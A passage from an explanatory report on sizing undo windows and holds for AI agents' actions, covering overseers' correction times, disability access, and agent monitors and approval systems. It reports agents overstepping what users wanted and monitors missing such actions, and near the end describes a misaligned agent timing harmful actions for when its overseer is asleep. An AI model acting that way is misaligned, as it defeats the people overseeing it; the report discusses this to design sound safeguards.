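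Ten blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the agent on which Morae is based:

| Average | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time spent completing tasks | 129 s | 87 s | 56 s |
| Self-rated awareness of results, out of 7 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The extra time went mainly into making choices. Operator showed its work as a stream of images from a remote browser, which a screen reader can't read. One participant who used Operator "often felt uncertain" about whether the changes had taken effect.

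The ratings are weaker evidence that Morae helps people notice errors. In the experiments with sighted people described earlier, participants' confidence poorly predicted whether they had caught a mistake, and Peng and colleagues did not plant errors to see who would detect them. Their results do show that a pause can spare the overseer from having to notice a choice the agent would otherwise have made silently. A pause helps less when the agent misreads the page without recognising any ambiguity.

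### Magnification, switches, cognitive disability and distance

People with low vision often enlarge part of the screen. At twice the normal width and height, they see only a quarter of the screen at a time, and at four times, one sixteenth, so a pop-up in the bottom corner may be out of view. Western Washington University's *Make status messages detectable semantically* warns that people using magnification may miss status messages for this reason, and O'Hara makes the same point about Undo buttons. A live region doesn't help someone who uses a magnifier without speech. This evidence comes from practitioners' experience rather than timed experiments.

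Some people with limited movement operate a computer with one or a few switches. Often, the software highlights one control after another, and the user presses the switch when it reaches the right one. If, for example, each control stays highlighted for two seconds, an Undo button 29 controls away takes 58 seconds to reach, even if the user sees the message immediately. Extending a five-second time limit tenfold, to 50 seconds, would not be enough.

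Even after noticing a message, people with cognitive disabilities may need more time to read and understand it, according to W3C. Assistive technology could hold back messages to avoid distracting them, but delaying a message about an agent's mistake leaves them less time to undo it. If the application can delay the agent's action, one solution is to let the user postpone the message without starting the undo countdown.

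Sighted people without disabilities face similar problems when they are away from the screen. The phone users in Pielot's field study took a median of about six minutes to attend to a message, so even if Gmail's 30-second undo window were ten times longer, it would close before most of them looked. The MiDAS notices and the stop commands to OpenClaw also failed because of the channel they were sent through. Longer display times, including those that users can set in some operating systems, help people who are at the device, but someone who is elsewhere needs the message to remain until they return and the action to still be reversible then.

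## Methods for estimating how long a person needs

To set an undo window, a designer needs to know how long the overseer is likely to take. Nuclear regulators and alarm engineers estimate this for trained operators, Android lets people set how long they need, and researchers have tried to predict it from phone use. An agent could combine parts of these methods to make its own estimate, though nobody designed them for overseers of AI agents.

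### Time required and time available in nuclear plants

During a fire at a nuclear power plant, operators may have to leave the control room to open a valve by hand or pull a fuse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how the agency judges whether they can do this in time. The time available runs from the first cue, such as a fire alarm, until harm occurs. The time required covers diagnosing the problem, fetching equipment, travelling to the valve, operating it and checking that it worked.

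The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it in varying conditions with a high success rate. Likewise, a developer who restores a file by clicking Undo has shown only that the undo is feasible.

To measure the time required, the plant chooses a crew at random and times it carrying out the action. It should not limit the choice to recently trained crews or lay out the tools beforehand. Drills still leave out smoke, locked doors and the chance that the right person is at the far end of the site, so analysts add time for these. If a fault could occur at any moment, they assume it occurs when the operators would have the least time to respond. For an AI agent that works through the night, the worst moment might be just after the person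 overseeing it falls asleep.

In 2004 a panel of six experts considered how much time to add to the times measured in drills. In one scenario, operators were assumed to take 24 minutes to protect a cooling system in a drill, and the experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. The panel eventually agreed that the time available should be at least twice the drill time. The NRC had found no suitable data from which to derive such a margin, and it later abandoned the rule the panel was helping to prepare. It warns analysts not to treat the factor of two as a general requirement.

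In 2022 the NRC published a method called IDHEAS-ECA, which treats both times as uncertain. It starts with the period from the beginning of an event until action no longer helps, then subtracts the delay before operators receive and acknowledge a cue. What remains is the time available. The working definition of recoverability instead adds this delay to the correction time, but the comparison is the same: *D* + *A* ≤ *W* − *N* is just *N* + *D* + *A* ≤ *W* rearranged. The probability of running out of time is

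**P_t = P(time required > time available)**

Suppose half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The NRC calculated P_t for several assumptions about how the time available varies:

| Distribution of the time available | Probability of running out of time |
|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull | 2.5% |
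| Always exactly 30 minutes | 0.013% |

Ignoring the variation makes the risk look about 22 times smaller than it is in the lognormal case. The same would apply to an undo window that ends when somebody opens an email, but not to Gmail's fixed 30-second window.

The NRC recommends modeling the time required with a lognormal distribution, in which most times lie near the median but a few are much longer. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that this distribution fitted operators' completion times better than three alternatives. For actions in the control room, they put σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times, at 0.28, so the slowest 5% of crews take more than about 1.6 times the median. The NRC cautions that times may vary more outside the control room. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) similarly warns that a single estimate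 can hide differences between crews.

People can also fail when they have plenty of time. IDHEAS-ECA therefore includes a separate probability, P_c, that operators miss the cue, misunderstand it, make the wrong decision or carry out the action incorrectly. The overall probability of failure is

**P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)**

The factor 1 − P_c plays much the same role as *q*, the probability of ever noticing a mistake, though it also covers misunderstandings and slips.

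The NRC has also applied the method to a short deadline, comparing the time people needed in a confined-space scenario with the 60 seconds they had. But nuclear operators are an optimistic model for most people overseeing AI agents, because they train for the event and, under NUREG-1852, should have no competing duties while they respond.

### Alarms in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants make a similar comparison for individual alarms. The international standard for alarm systems, IEC 62682, divides the operator's task into detecting, diagnosing and responding (IEC 2014 and later editions).

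The 2022 edition (IEC, 2022) also has clauses on the consequence threshold (the point at which harm occurs) and the allowable response time (the longest an operator can take after the alarm and still prevent the harm).

Suppose a tank fills by 2 cm a minute and overflows at 300 cm. The operator needs 12 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and close a valve, and liquid already in the pipe keeps arriving for three more minutes after that. The level rises 30 cm in those 15 minutes, so the alarm has to sound by 270 cm. A lower setting would allow more time but cause more false alarms.

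When engineers review which alarms a plant needs, they record each alarm's cause, consequence, corrective action and time to respond, according to the safety consultancy exida. Designers of agents could keep the same record for each kind of notification. If nobody can name a corrective action that fits into the time to respond, the notification only informs the overseer of a loss.

Operators can fail even when they have enough time. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) suggests assuming a 90% chance of a successful response if the operator always monitors the process and has clear indications, suitable training and more than 20 minutes. Few users of agents are likely to meet all these conditions. ISA (2016), a publication of the International Society of Automation, cautions that engineers can estimate human performance but not calculate it. It questions whether a designer could confidently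 assume that an operator would fail only once in 100 alarms.

### Android's "Time to take action"

Android phones let people state how much time they need. Google's *Change time to take action* describes an accessibility setting for temporary messages that ask the user to do something. The user can keep the default or choose 10 seconds, 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes.

An app has to ask for this information, which it can do by calling the function calculateRecommendedTimeoutMillis before it shows a message. The app passes in the planned display time and whether the message contains icons, text or controls, and Android returns a recommended time for that user. Android Developers' *AccessibilityManager* explains that some people need longer to review controls, reach them or activate assistive technology. In sample code from the developer site droidcon (2025), the app replaces a pop-up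 hint's usual 10-second display time with the recommended time.

The setting works whatever someone's reason for needing longer, and it works from the first day, before the app has collected any data. For the screen-reader user who needed about 40 seconds to reach and press an Undo button, the 30-second option would be too short, but one minute would leave almost 20 seconds to spare. Two minutes is 24 times the original five-second display, well beyond W3C's tenfold rule.

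Google notes that not all apps support the setting. It also changes only how long a message stays visible. If a server erases a deleted folder after 30 seconds, an Undo button shown for two minutes won't work for the last 90 seconds, so the app would also have to make the server wait longer before erasing the folder. Panula, who writes a newsletter on accessible Android apps, also recommends offering another way to complete the action.

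### Predicting attention from phone use

A phone can also estimate whether its owner is likely to look at it soon. Pielot and colleagues used two weeks of data from 24 people to predict who would respond quickly to phone messages. Useful clues included recent screen activity, use of the notification list, the ringer setting and the proximity sensor, which can detect that a phone is covered.

One model predicted whether someone would view a message within a few minutes with 70.6% accuracy. When it predicted that they would, it was right 81.2% of the time. If an agent relied on these predictions and allowed only those few minutes for undoing a mistake, almost one in five of the people it expected to look in time would not have seen the message before the deadline.

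In *I'll Be There for You* (2015), Dingler and Pielot analysed more than 55,000 messages to 42 people and predicted their attentiveness with close to 80% accuracy. The participants were attentive for about 12 hours a day. When their attention lapsed, it returned within five minutes in 75% of cases.

Phones and habits have changed since these studies, so the percentages may no longer hold. The models also predict only whether people will look at a message, not whether they will understand it. An agent could use such a prediction to judge whether an overseer is probably available, but it would still need an estimate of how long the slowest responses take.

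### A procedure an agent could follow

An agent usually doesn't know which of its actions will be mistakes. Before any action that could do serious harm, it would therefore have to estimate how long its particular overseer would need to correct the action if it were wrong.

The agent would start by identifying the channel and the overseer's state. It needs separate estimates for an overseer who is typing at the computer, one with a phone in their pocket and one who is asleep. It also needs separate estimates for a message read on a screen and the same message heard as speech. To judge the overseer's state, the agent can use recent activity, a calendar or working hours that the overseer has entered. If the overseer has stated how much time they need, the agent should treat this as a minimum, even if its own data suggest they are faster.

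Next, the agent estimates the time to notice from past acknowledgements in the same circumstances. If a notification went out ten minutes after the action and the overseer acknowledged it two minutes later, the time to notice was twelve minutes.

Some errors will still be unnoticed when the recording ends. Statisticians call these **censored observations**. The time to notice was longer than the recording by an unknown amount. Suppose the agent has records of eight errors. The overseer noticed five of them, after 2, 4, 7, 15 and 40 minutes. The other three were still unnoticed when recording stopped, after 10 minutes for one and an hour for the other two.

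If the agent discards those three, it will conclude that the overseer notices every error within 40 minutes. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical research, keeps each error in the calculation for as long as the recording lasted. Each time the overseer notices an error, the method multiplies the share still unnoticed by the fraction of the remaining errors that stayed hidden:

7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.31

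The denominator falls from six to four because the overseer noticed one error after seven minutes and the recording of another stopped after ten. By this estimate, the overseer notices about 69% of errors within an hour. The method assumes that when a recording stops is unrelated to how noticeable the error is.

These eight records can't show whether the remaining 31% would be discovered later or never. To estimate *q*, the agent's operator needs much longer records. Someone also has to audit a sample of the agent's past work, or plant harmless errors with the overseer's consent, so that the records include errors the overseer missed.

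The agent then adds the time to decide and act. It shouldn't just add up the medians, because a few very slow cases can dominate the total. If it has complete records, it can use the total time from each past case. This also preserves any connection between the parts. For example, a person on a train may be slow both to notice a message and to reach a computer. Without complete records, the agent can draw a plausible value for each part, add up the values, and repeat this thousands of times.

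Practice runs could supply some of the missing times. For example, the overseer could restore an unimportant file once, using their own device and assistive technology. Researchers are also timing smaller steps. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, by Yang, Boring and Park, studies how long nuclear operators take to do elementary tasks. Asking people to guess their times is less reliable because, as the NRC notes, operators can be optimistic about how quickly they will act.

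Finally, the agent chooses a window long enough for a slow case. For a 95% target, this is the time within which the overseer would correct 95% of all errors, counting those never noticed as failures. If a smooth curve such as the lognormal doesn't fit the correction times, the agent can use percentiles directly. The NRC allows this when people fall into two distinct groups, which could easily happen if some overseers are at their desks and others are out.

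### A worked example

Suppose an overseer's correction time is lognormal, with a median of 6 minutes and a σ of 1.2. These figures are invented. The large σ reflects an overseer who sometimes responds at once and sometimes is busy elsewhere, and it means that the slowest 5% of corrections take more than seven times the median. The chance of finishing within *w* minutes is

P(correction time ≤ *w*) = Φ(ln(*w*/6) ÷ 1.2)

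where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, available in any spreadsheet. For one hour, ln(60/6) ÷ 1.2 is 1.92, and Φ(1.92) is about 97%. The last column of the table assumes that the overseer never notices one error in five, so each probability is multiplied by 0.8.

| Undo window | Success if the overseer notices every error | Success if one error in five is never noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2% | 2% |
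| 2 minutes | 18% | 14% |
| 6 minutes (the median) | 50% | 40% |
| 12.3 minutes (the average) | 73% | 58% |
| 43 minutes | 95% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 78% |
| 48 hours | Over 99.9% | 80% |

If the window equaled the average correction time, even an overseer who notices everything would still run out of time on more than a quarter of corrections. The nuclear experts' factor of two wouldn't be enough either. Twice the median is enough time for about 99% of crews when σ is 0.28, as in a control room, but for only 72% of this overseer's corrections, where σ is 1.2.

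If an overseer never notices one error in five, they can't undo 95% of errors, however long the undo window is. Extending the window from one hour to 48 raises the share undone by only two percentage points. To reach 95% with a one-hour window, the overseer would have to notice almost 98% of errors, so the agent should make its errors easier to notice or avoid relying on the undo.

A log of Undo clicks is also a poor source of data, as the example shows. If the button disappears after 30 seconds, the log contains only the 2% of corrections made within that time, which take about 21 seconds on average. A designer who looked only at the log would think 30 seconds was more than enough, although the median correction takes six minutes. Each time the button disappears unused after a known error, the agent should record a censored observation at 30 seconds.

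### Where the estimate can go wrong

Serious errors are rare, so the agent will have little evidence about them. To be 95% confident that an overseer corrects at least 95% of a certain kind of error in time, the agent would need to observe 59 independent errors, even if the overseer never failed. At one error a month, that would take almost five years, and by then both the agent and the overseer's habits would have changed.

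The agent can use data on more common errors or on other people, but either may mislead it. Someone who quickly spots a missing file may overlook a wrong number in a spreadsheet. Data from many users can also hide the fact that the design excludes someone. A 95% success rate might mean that everyone fails occasionally, or that 19 people always succeed and the twentieth, perhaps the only one using a screen reader, never does. An agent with little data on a new overseer should therefore start with a long window and shorten it only as it gathers evidence.

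The time a person needs can also change, since an overseer may break a wrist, start a job with long meetings, or come to trust the agent and check it less often. Giving recent records more weight helps, but makes the estimate depend on even fewer records. Changing the window can also change the correction time. Drivers, for example, took longer to respond when the situation was less urgent. The agent should therefore keep checking its predictions against what happens. If it predicts a 95% chance that each of 200 known errors will be corrected in time, and the overseer corrects only 160, its estimates are much too optimistic.

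Sleep can invalidate an estimate based on daytime data. In the worked example's distribution, about 1 in 8,000 delays is longer than eight hours, but most people are unavailable for that long every night. If errors occur at random times, and the overseer sleeps eight hours a night and responds as usual after waking, a one-hour window is long enough for about 68% of errors instead of 97%.

Knowing the overseer's schedule helps more than fitting a better curve. If the agent acts at 11 p.m. and the overseer sleeps until 7 a.m., a 95% chance of success requires a window of about 8 hours and 43 minutes. Absences for holidays or illness can last much longer and are harder to predict from past responses. When the agent has no sign that the overseer is available, it should not assume an ordinary working day.

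The hardest problem is that people can acknowledge an alert without understanding it. They dismiss notifications to clear the screen, and may tap "OK" without reading the message. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were often confident in programs that still contained a defect. If the overseer in the worked example fails to understand a quarter of the alerts they acknowledge, and never returns to that quarter, the success rate for a one-hour window falls from 97% to 73%.

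If an agent bases the undo window on how quickly people acknowledge its alerts, someone who dismisses every alert within two seconds would get the shortest window, even if they read none of them. A better measure is whether people correctly fix a planted error when the agent reports it. The agent could also occasionally ask a question that requires reading the alert, such as which of two folders it deleted, though people may dismiss these too if they are frequent.

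## Systems that delay, hold or pause an agent's actions

Researchers and AI companies have built systems that hold an agent's action, cancel it or repair its effects. These systems differ most in what they do when the overseer doesn't respond. The overseer may agree, be asleep or never have received the message, and the software usually can't distinguish these cases.

### When silence counts as refusal

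*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do on a person's own computer. Whoever sets an agent's permissions can list actions that need approval, such as changes to a certain folder. PunkGo holds any listed action, and the agent can continue with other work in the meantime. An unanswered request stays open unless someone has set a timeout, in which case it counts as refused when the time runs out.

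Each agent has a budget, and PunkGo reserves part of it for every action on hold. If the person refuses or the time runs out, the agent loses 20% of the reserved amount, which discourages it from flooding people with requests. It loses the same share if the time runs out because the person is asleep. With a budget of 100 and 15 reserved per file change, both figures from Zhang's tests, six unanswered requests tie up 90. The agent then doesn't have enough left for another file change until somebody answers or the requests expire.

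PunkGo needs only about 3 milliseconds to process a hold and its approval, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the person to respond. But PunkGo records actions and does not carry them out. According to Zhang, agents change files and run commands themselves, then submit the results. A hold therefore prevents harm only if other software makes the agent wait for approval before it acts.

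*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) presents a system of the same name that stands between an agent and its tools. The system permits, denies or defers each action, and the tools reject any request that lacks a signed permit. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. A deferred action waits for a person's answer, new information or a timeout. If Faramesh can't reach a decision because of a timeout or failure, it denies the action.

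After a person approves an action, Faramesh evaluates it again under current conditions before releasing it, which is useful when the approval comes long after the request. For example, an agent might ask to delete a folder at 11 p.m. and the overseer might approve at 7 a.m., after a colleague has added files overnight. Faramesh can then deny the deletion if its rules take such changes into account.

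Refusing an agent's request by default when no one answers is safe only if doing nothing is harmless. For example, if an agent asks at 11 p.m. whether to cancel a hotel room that becomes non-refundable at midnight, and the overseer is asleep, the booking stands and the overseer has to pay for it.

### Pausing when the user is away

A product can also check whether the user is present before anything goes wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operated a web browser, on 17 July 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Its "watch mode" required supervision on certain websites and paused the agent when the user became inactive, VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Inactivity is only a rough sign of absence, because someone who is reading closely or listening to a screen reader may not touch the mouse or keyboard for a while.

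OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work instead. Unlike the withdrawn product, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser continues tasks in the background after the user leaves the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The browser is designed to ask for confirmation before an action that may be difficult to undo, and the task then waits for an answer.

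At first the cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites, which limited what it could do while the user was away. In August 2026 Notebookcheck reported that it could now work on sites that require a login, once the user has entered the password. So users who are away now rely more on the agent to recognise which actions are hard to undo.

### When silence lets the action go ahead

Some systems proceed unless they detect a reason to stop. *RASSG* (Hu and Wang, 2026) presents one for voice assistants that start a task before the user has finished speaking. If a user says "book it for 3 p.m., no, 4 p.m.", the assistant may already have begun booking the earlier time.

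RASSG starts the task once three successive speech-recognition results agree. It then estimates the probability *p* that the request is wrong or that the user will change it, and cancels if

cost of a wrong action × *p* > cost of cancelling + value of the work lost × (1 − *p*)

If these costs are 10, 1 and 2, the software cancels when *p* exceeds 25%. It applies this rule at the last moment a cancellation can still take effect, to give the user more time to finish the sentence. The software makes a decision every 320 milliseconds, and a cancellation takes effect after 20 milliseconds. If a booking becomes irreversible after two seconds, the last useful decision comes at about 1.92 seconds.

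In tests with simulated tools, cancellation reduced the share of cases in which an outdated request took effect from 49.92% to 3.15% on synthetic recordings of speakers correcting themselves. On two other sets of recordings, the share was still 57% and 55% with cancellation, largely because the software misunderstood requests even when it had them in full.

The same reasoning applies to a person, who needs much longer than 20 milliseconds. The overseer in the previous section's worked example completes 95% of corrections within 43 minutes. If an action becomes irreversible after an hour, the agent has to alert this person within the first 17 minutes.

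The interface in *Task-State Governance* also lets the agent continue until the user steps in. A pause takes effect at the next step and discards any action the agent was still preparing, but it can't recall one the agent has already sent. Before a rollback, a preview lists the steps that the software would restore. The preview can help users understand and decide faster, but only if they have noticed that something is wrong.

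In an experiment, 37 people supervised recorded runs with this interface and with an ordinary chat window. They rated their control over recovery at 5.6 out of 7 with the new interface and 4.6 with the chat. Eleven of them used the rollback with the new interface, compared with two with the chat. But their interventions achieved the intended result in 12 of 35 scored cases with each interface. They took a median of 85.3 seconds to intervene with the new interface and 65.7 seconds with the chat, though this difference may be due to chance.

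### When software responds instead of the person

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built AIR, a system that handles incidents without waiting for a person. After an agent uses a tool, AIR checks the result against rules written in ordinary language, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". If a rule matches, the agent repairs the damage and ends the task. AIR then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

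| Type of agent | Average time to check | Average time to respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 17.4 s |
| Household tasks in a simulator | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 30.8 s |
| Web browser | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 37.7 s |

AIR's whole process usually took far less than the six minutes that phone users typically took to attend to a message. But in the coding tests, AIR detected all eight deletions of sensitive files and could restore none of them, because it checked only after each file was gone. Xiao and colleagues suggest a short delay between steps, which would give AIR time to stop the next action but wouldn't bring back a file lost in the previous one. The checks made harmless tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

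In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model instead of a person reviews commands and other potentially risky actions before they run, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude stops and asks the user. If it is running without an interface for asking, the process ends.

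In tests, this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history. These results come from a version using Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model may do better.

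Auto mode skips the check for edits inside the project folder, since users can review them through version control. These edits happen immediately because they can be undone, but auto mode doesn't account for whether the particular user will review them before something else overwrites them.

OpenAI monitors agents that use its Astra models while they work. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the monitor pauses or ends a session if the agent may have misread its instructions, for example before or after a destructive change. A paused task resumes only after the user reviews the findings and allows it to continue. On a phone, the user may get no detailed explanation and no way to resume, so the time needed to understand the problem again depends on the channel. The monitor runs alongside the agent through the programming interface, so a fast action may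 finish before the pause.

### Choosing a response

None of these systems bases its response on an estimate of how long a particular overseer needs. The procedure in the previous section could provide that estimate.

If the undo window is longer than the overseer needs for, say, 95% of corrections, the agent can act at once. If the window is too short, the least disruptive remedy is often to keep a backup for longer, because nobody has to wait. Restoring a backup can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so the software would hold those before sending them.

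If the overseer never notices certain mistakes, the software has to notify them in a different way, perhaps by adding a spoken alert or a daily list of deletions. If no acceptable hold is long enough for the overseer to catch a mistake, the software should ask first, so that the action goes ahead only if the overseer answers.

When several responses are possible, the software can compare their expected costs:

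expected cost = cost of the response + *e* × *H* × (1 − *R*)

where *e* is the probability that the action is a mistake, *H* is the harm if the mistake becomes permanent, and *R* is the probability that the overseer prevents or corrects it in time.

The table applies this to a deletion with a 2% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of $5,000, so *e* × *H* is $100. As in the worked example, the overseer never notices one mistake in five. All the costs are invented.

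| Response | *R* | Cost of the response | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, with 30 seconds to undo | 2% | $0 | $98 | $98 |
| Keep a backup for 48 hours | 80% | $0.10 | $20 | $20.10 |
| Hold for an hour | 78% | $10 | $22 | $32 |
| Ask first | 60% | $2 | $40 | $42 |
| Keep a backup for 48 hours and send a clearer alert | 98% | $1.10 | $2 | $3.10 |

The 60% figure for asking first is a rough guess based on Yan's experiment, in which people asked to approve or reject every action rejected 60% of the overreaching ones. The clearer alert raises the share of mistakes the overseer notices to 98%, which helps more here than any delay.

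The choice would be different for payments, because there is no backup to restore. If the overseer is asleep, a system that holds payments for an hour and then sends them would let every mistake through. If the system required approval instead, the payments would wait until morning.

### One deletion and three users

Suppose an agent is about to move an old project folder at 11 p.m. to a recycle bin that empties after an hour. One user is watching the screen, another is asleep until 7 a.m., and a third is using the computer with a screen reader. The times for the watching user and the screen-reader user are illustrative.

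| | Watching user | Sleeping user | Screen-reader user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed for 95% of corrections | 3 minutes | 8 hours 43 minutes | 4 minutes if they hear every alert |
| Time until the bin empties | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Problem | None | The bin empties too soon | The user may miss the only alert |
| Response | Delete now and show a notice | Delete now and keep the folder for 24 hours | Delete now and add a lasting, accessible notice |

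Keeping the folder for 24 hours would not help the screen-reader user much, because they already have plenty of time once they know about the deletion. A louder alert would do little more than wake the sleeping user.

If the folder is on a server without a recycle bin, the agent can first copy the folder to a place it can't delete from, and the choices stay the same. If it can't make a copy, it should ask all three users. The watching user can answer in seconds. The screen-reader user needs a dialog box that takes keyboard focus and doesn't time out while they listen. The sleeping user's folder should stay where it is until morning.

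### Using the estimate in training

Developers could also use the estimate to train an agent, by reducing its reward for actions that the overseer probably couldn't correct in time:

reward = reward for the task − *k* × (1 − *R*) − cost of interrupting the overseer

Here *k* is the penalty's weight, and *R* is the probability that the overseer could correct the action before its undo window closes. The penalty applies even when the action turns out to be right, because the agent doesn't know in advance which of its actions are mistakes.

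Suppose the task is worth 10 and *k* is 5. An agent that permanently deletes a folder gets 5. If it moves the folder to the one-hour bin instead, it gets about 9.85 when the overseer is awake and has a 97% chance of correcting a mistake within the hour, but only 5 when the overseer is asleep. Keeping the folder for 24 hours gets it almost 10 in both cases. If the penalty for waking the overseer to ask is 3, the agent gets at most 7 by doing so. Over many such tasks, it should learn to keep deleted files for longer at night rather than wake the overseer.

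Real overseers make too few corrections to train an agent this way directly, so developers would have to simulate overseers. They would draw each correction time from records of real people and include some simulated overseers who never notice the mistake.

None of the researchers discussed here trained an agent with this penalty. The side-effect penalties of Krakovna and colleagues and of Turner and colleagues are similar in form, but leave out the time it takes to notice a mistake. RASSG compares the risk of a mistake with the time left to cancel, but it does so while the assistant is running, and it uses a fixed software delay instead of an estimate of how long a person would take. Hu and Wang trained RASSG's predictor to forecast whether speakers would correct themselves, not whether they could do so before a deadline.

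### Objections and replies

People use agents to save time, which is a strong reason not to hold every action. Most actions don't need a hold. Reading a file changes nothing, and keeping backups for longer delays nobody. The delay a hold causes also depends on when it comes. If a 20-minute job ends with an email that is held for ten minutes, only the email is late. If the hold comes halfway through and every later step depends on the held action, the whole job takes 30 minutes. Agents can therefore save time by leaving actions that need a hold until the end, although urgent ones, such as cancelling a hotel room before midnight, may not be able to wait.

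Automated monitors notice many problems faster than people do, but that doesn't necessarily make the overseer's correction time irrelevant. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 216 AI-written records of coding agents, half of which contained a violation such as leaking data. An AI model caught 95% of the violations, and 89% of those detections came within three steps of the violation's start, so it caught about 85% of all violations in time. A filter with 847 fixed patterns caught 86%, but only 23% of its detections were in time, no better than raising alarms at random.

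It makes sense to let a fast monitor pause an agent automatically, since a mistaken pause usually does little harm. But Felicia and colleagues estimate that about four in ten of the better monitor's alerts would be false if 8% of runs contained a violation, so a person would still have to review them. Many mistakes also break no rule, such as deleting the wrong one of two folders called "Taxes", and a monitor may not flag them. If a monitor catches 85% of mistakes in time and the overseer corrects 80% of the rest, together they handle 97%. That assumes the mistakes the monitor misses are no harder than others for a person to spot, which is probably optimistic.

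Asking first is safer than relying on undo for a large payment or anything else that can't be reversed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a checkpoint after the payment comes too late, but it also warns that constant requests for approval lead to habit and fatigue. Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They aren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may be fine, but they get little practice at refusing. People also know less before an action than after it. A request to "remove 14 duplicate files" sounds harmless until the user sees which files are gone. Asking about a few dangerous actions and keeping backups for the rest uses the overseer's attention better than asking about everything.

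Public documentation makes it hard to judge how well developers delay, hold or pause agents' actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 papers and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, six clearly showed where checkpoints were placed and two clearly showed recovery. Some developers may have such protections without describing them.

An easy undo could also make people careless, because they expect to be able to fix any mistake later. In the *Task-State Governance* experiment, people trusted the agent more with the new interface but did not intervene more successfully. This gives some reason for concern, though the experiment didn't measure whether they became less careful. How much carelessness matters depends on how well the undo works. If overseers correct 95% of mistakes in time, there would have to be twenty times as many mistakes for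 as many to become permanent as with no undo. If they correct only 40%, an increase of about two thirds is enough. Carelessness can also make people slower to notice mistakes.

The most serious objection is that an agent that doesn't share its overseer's goals could predict when the overseer won't notice a mistake, and act then. Training the agent on the estimate might improve those predictions. Separate software should therefore make the estimate and enforce the hold, as Faramesh enforces its decisions outside the agent. The agent needs to know only whether it may proceed, not when the overseer is likely to be asleep or distracted.

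An agent may learn its overseer's habits from emails or a calendar. Safeguards should therefore be stricter when the overseer is away, so that the agent gains nothing by waiting until then to act. Someone independent of the agent should also compare how long corrections were predicted to take with how long they actually took, and check whether risky actions are unusually frequent when the overseer is away.
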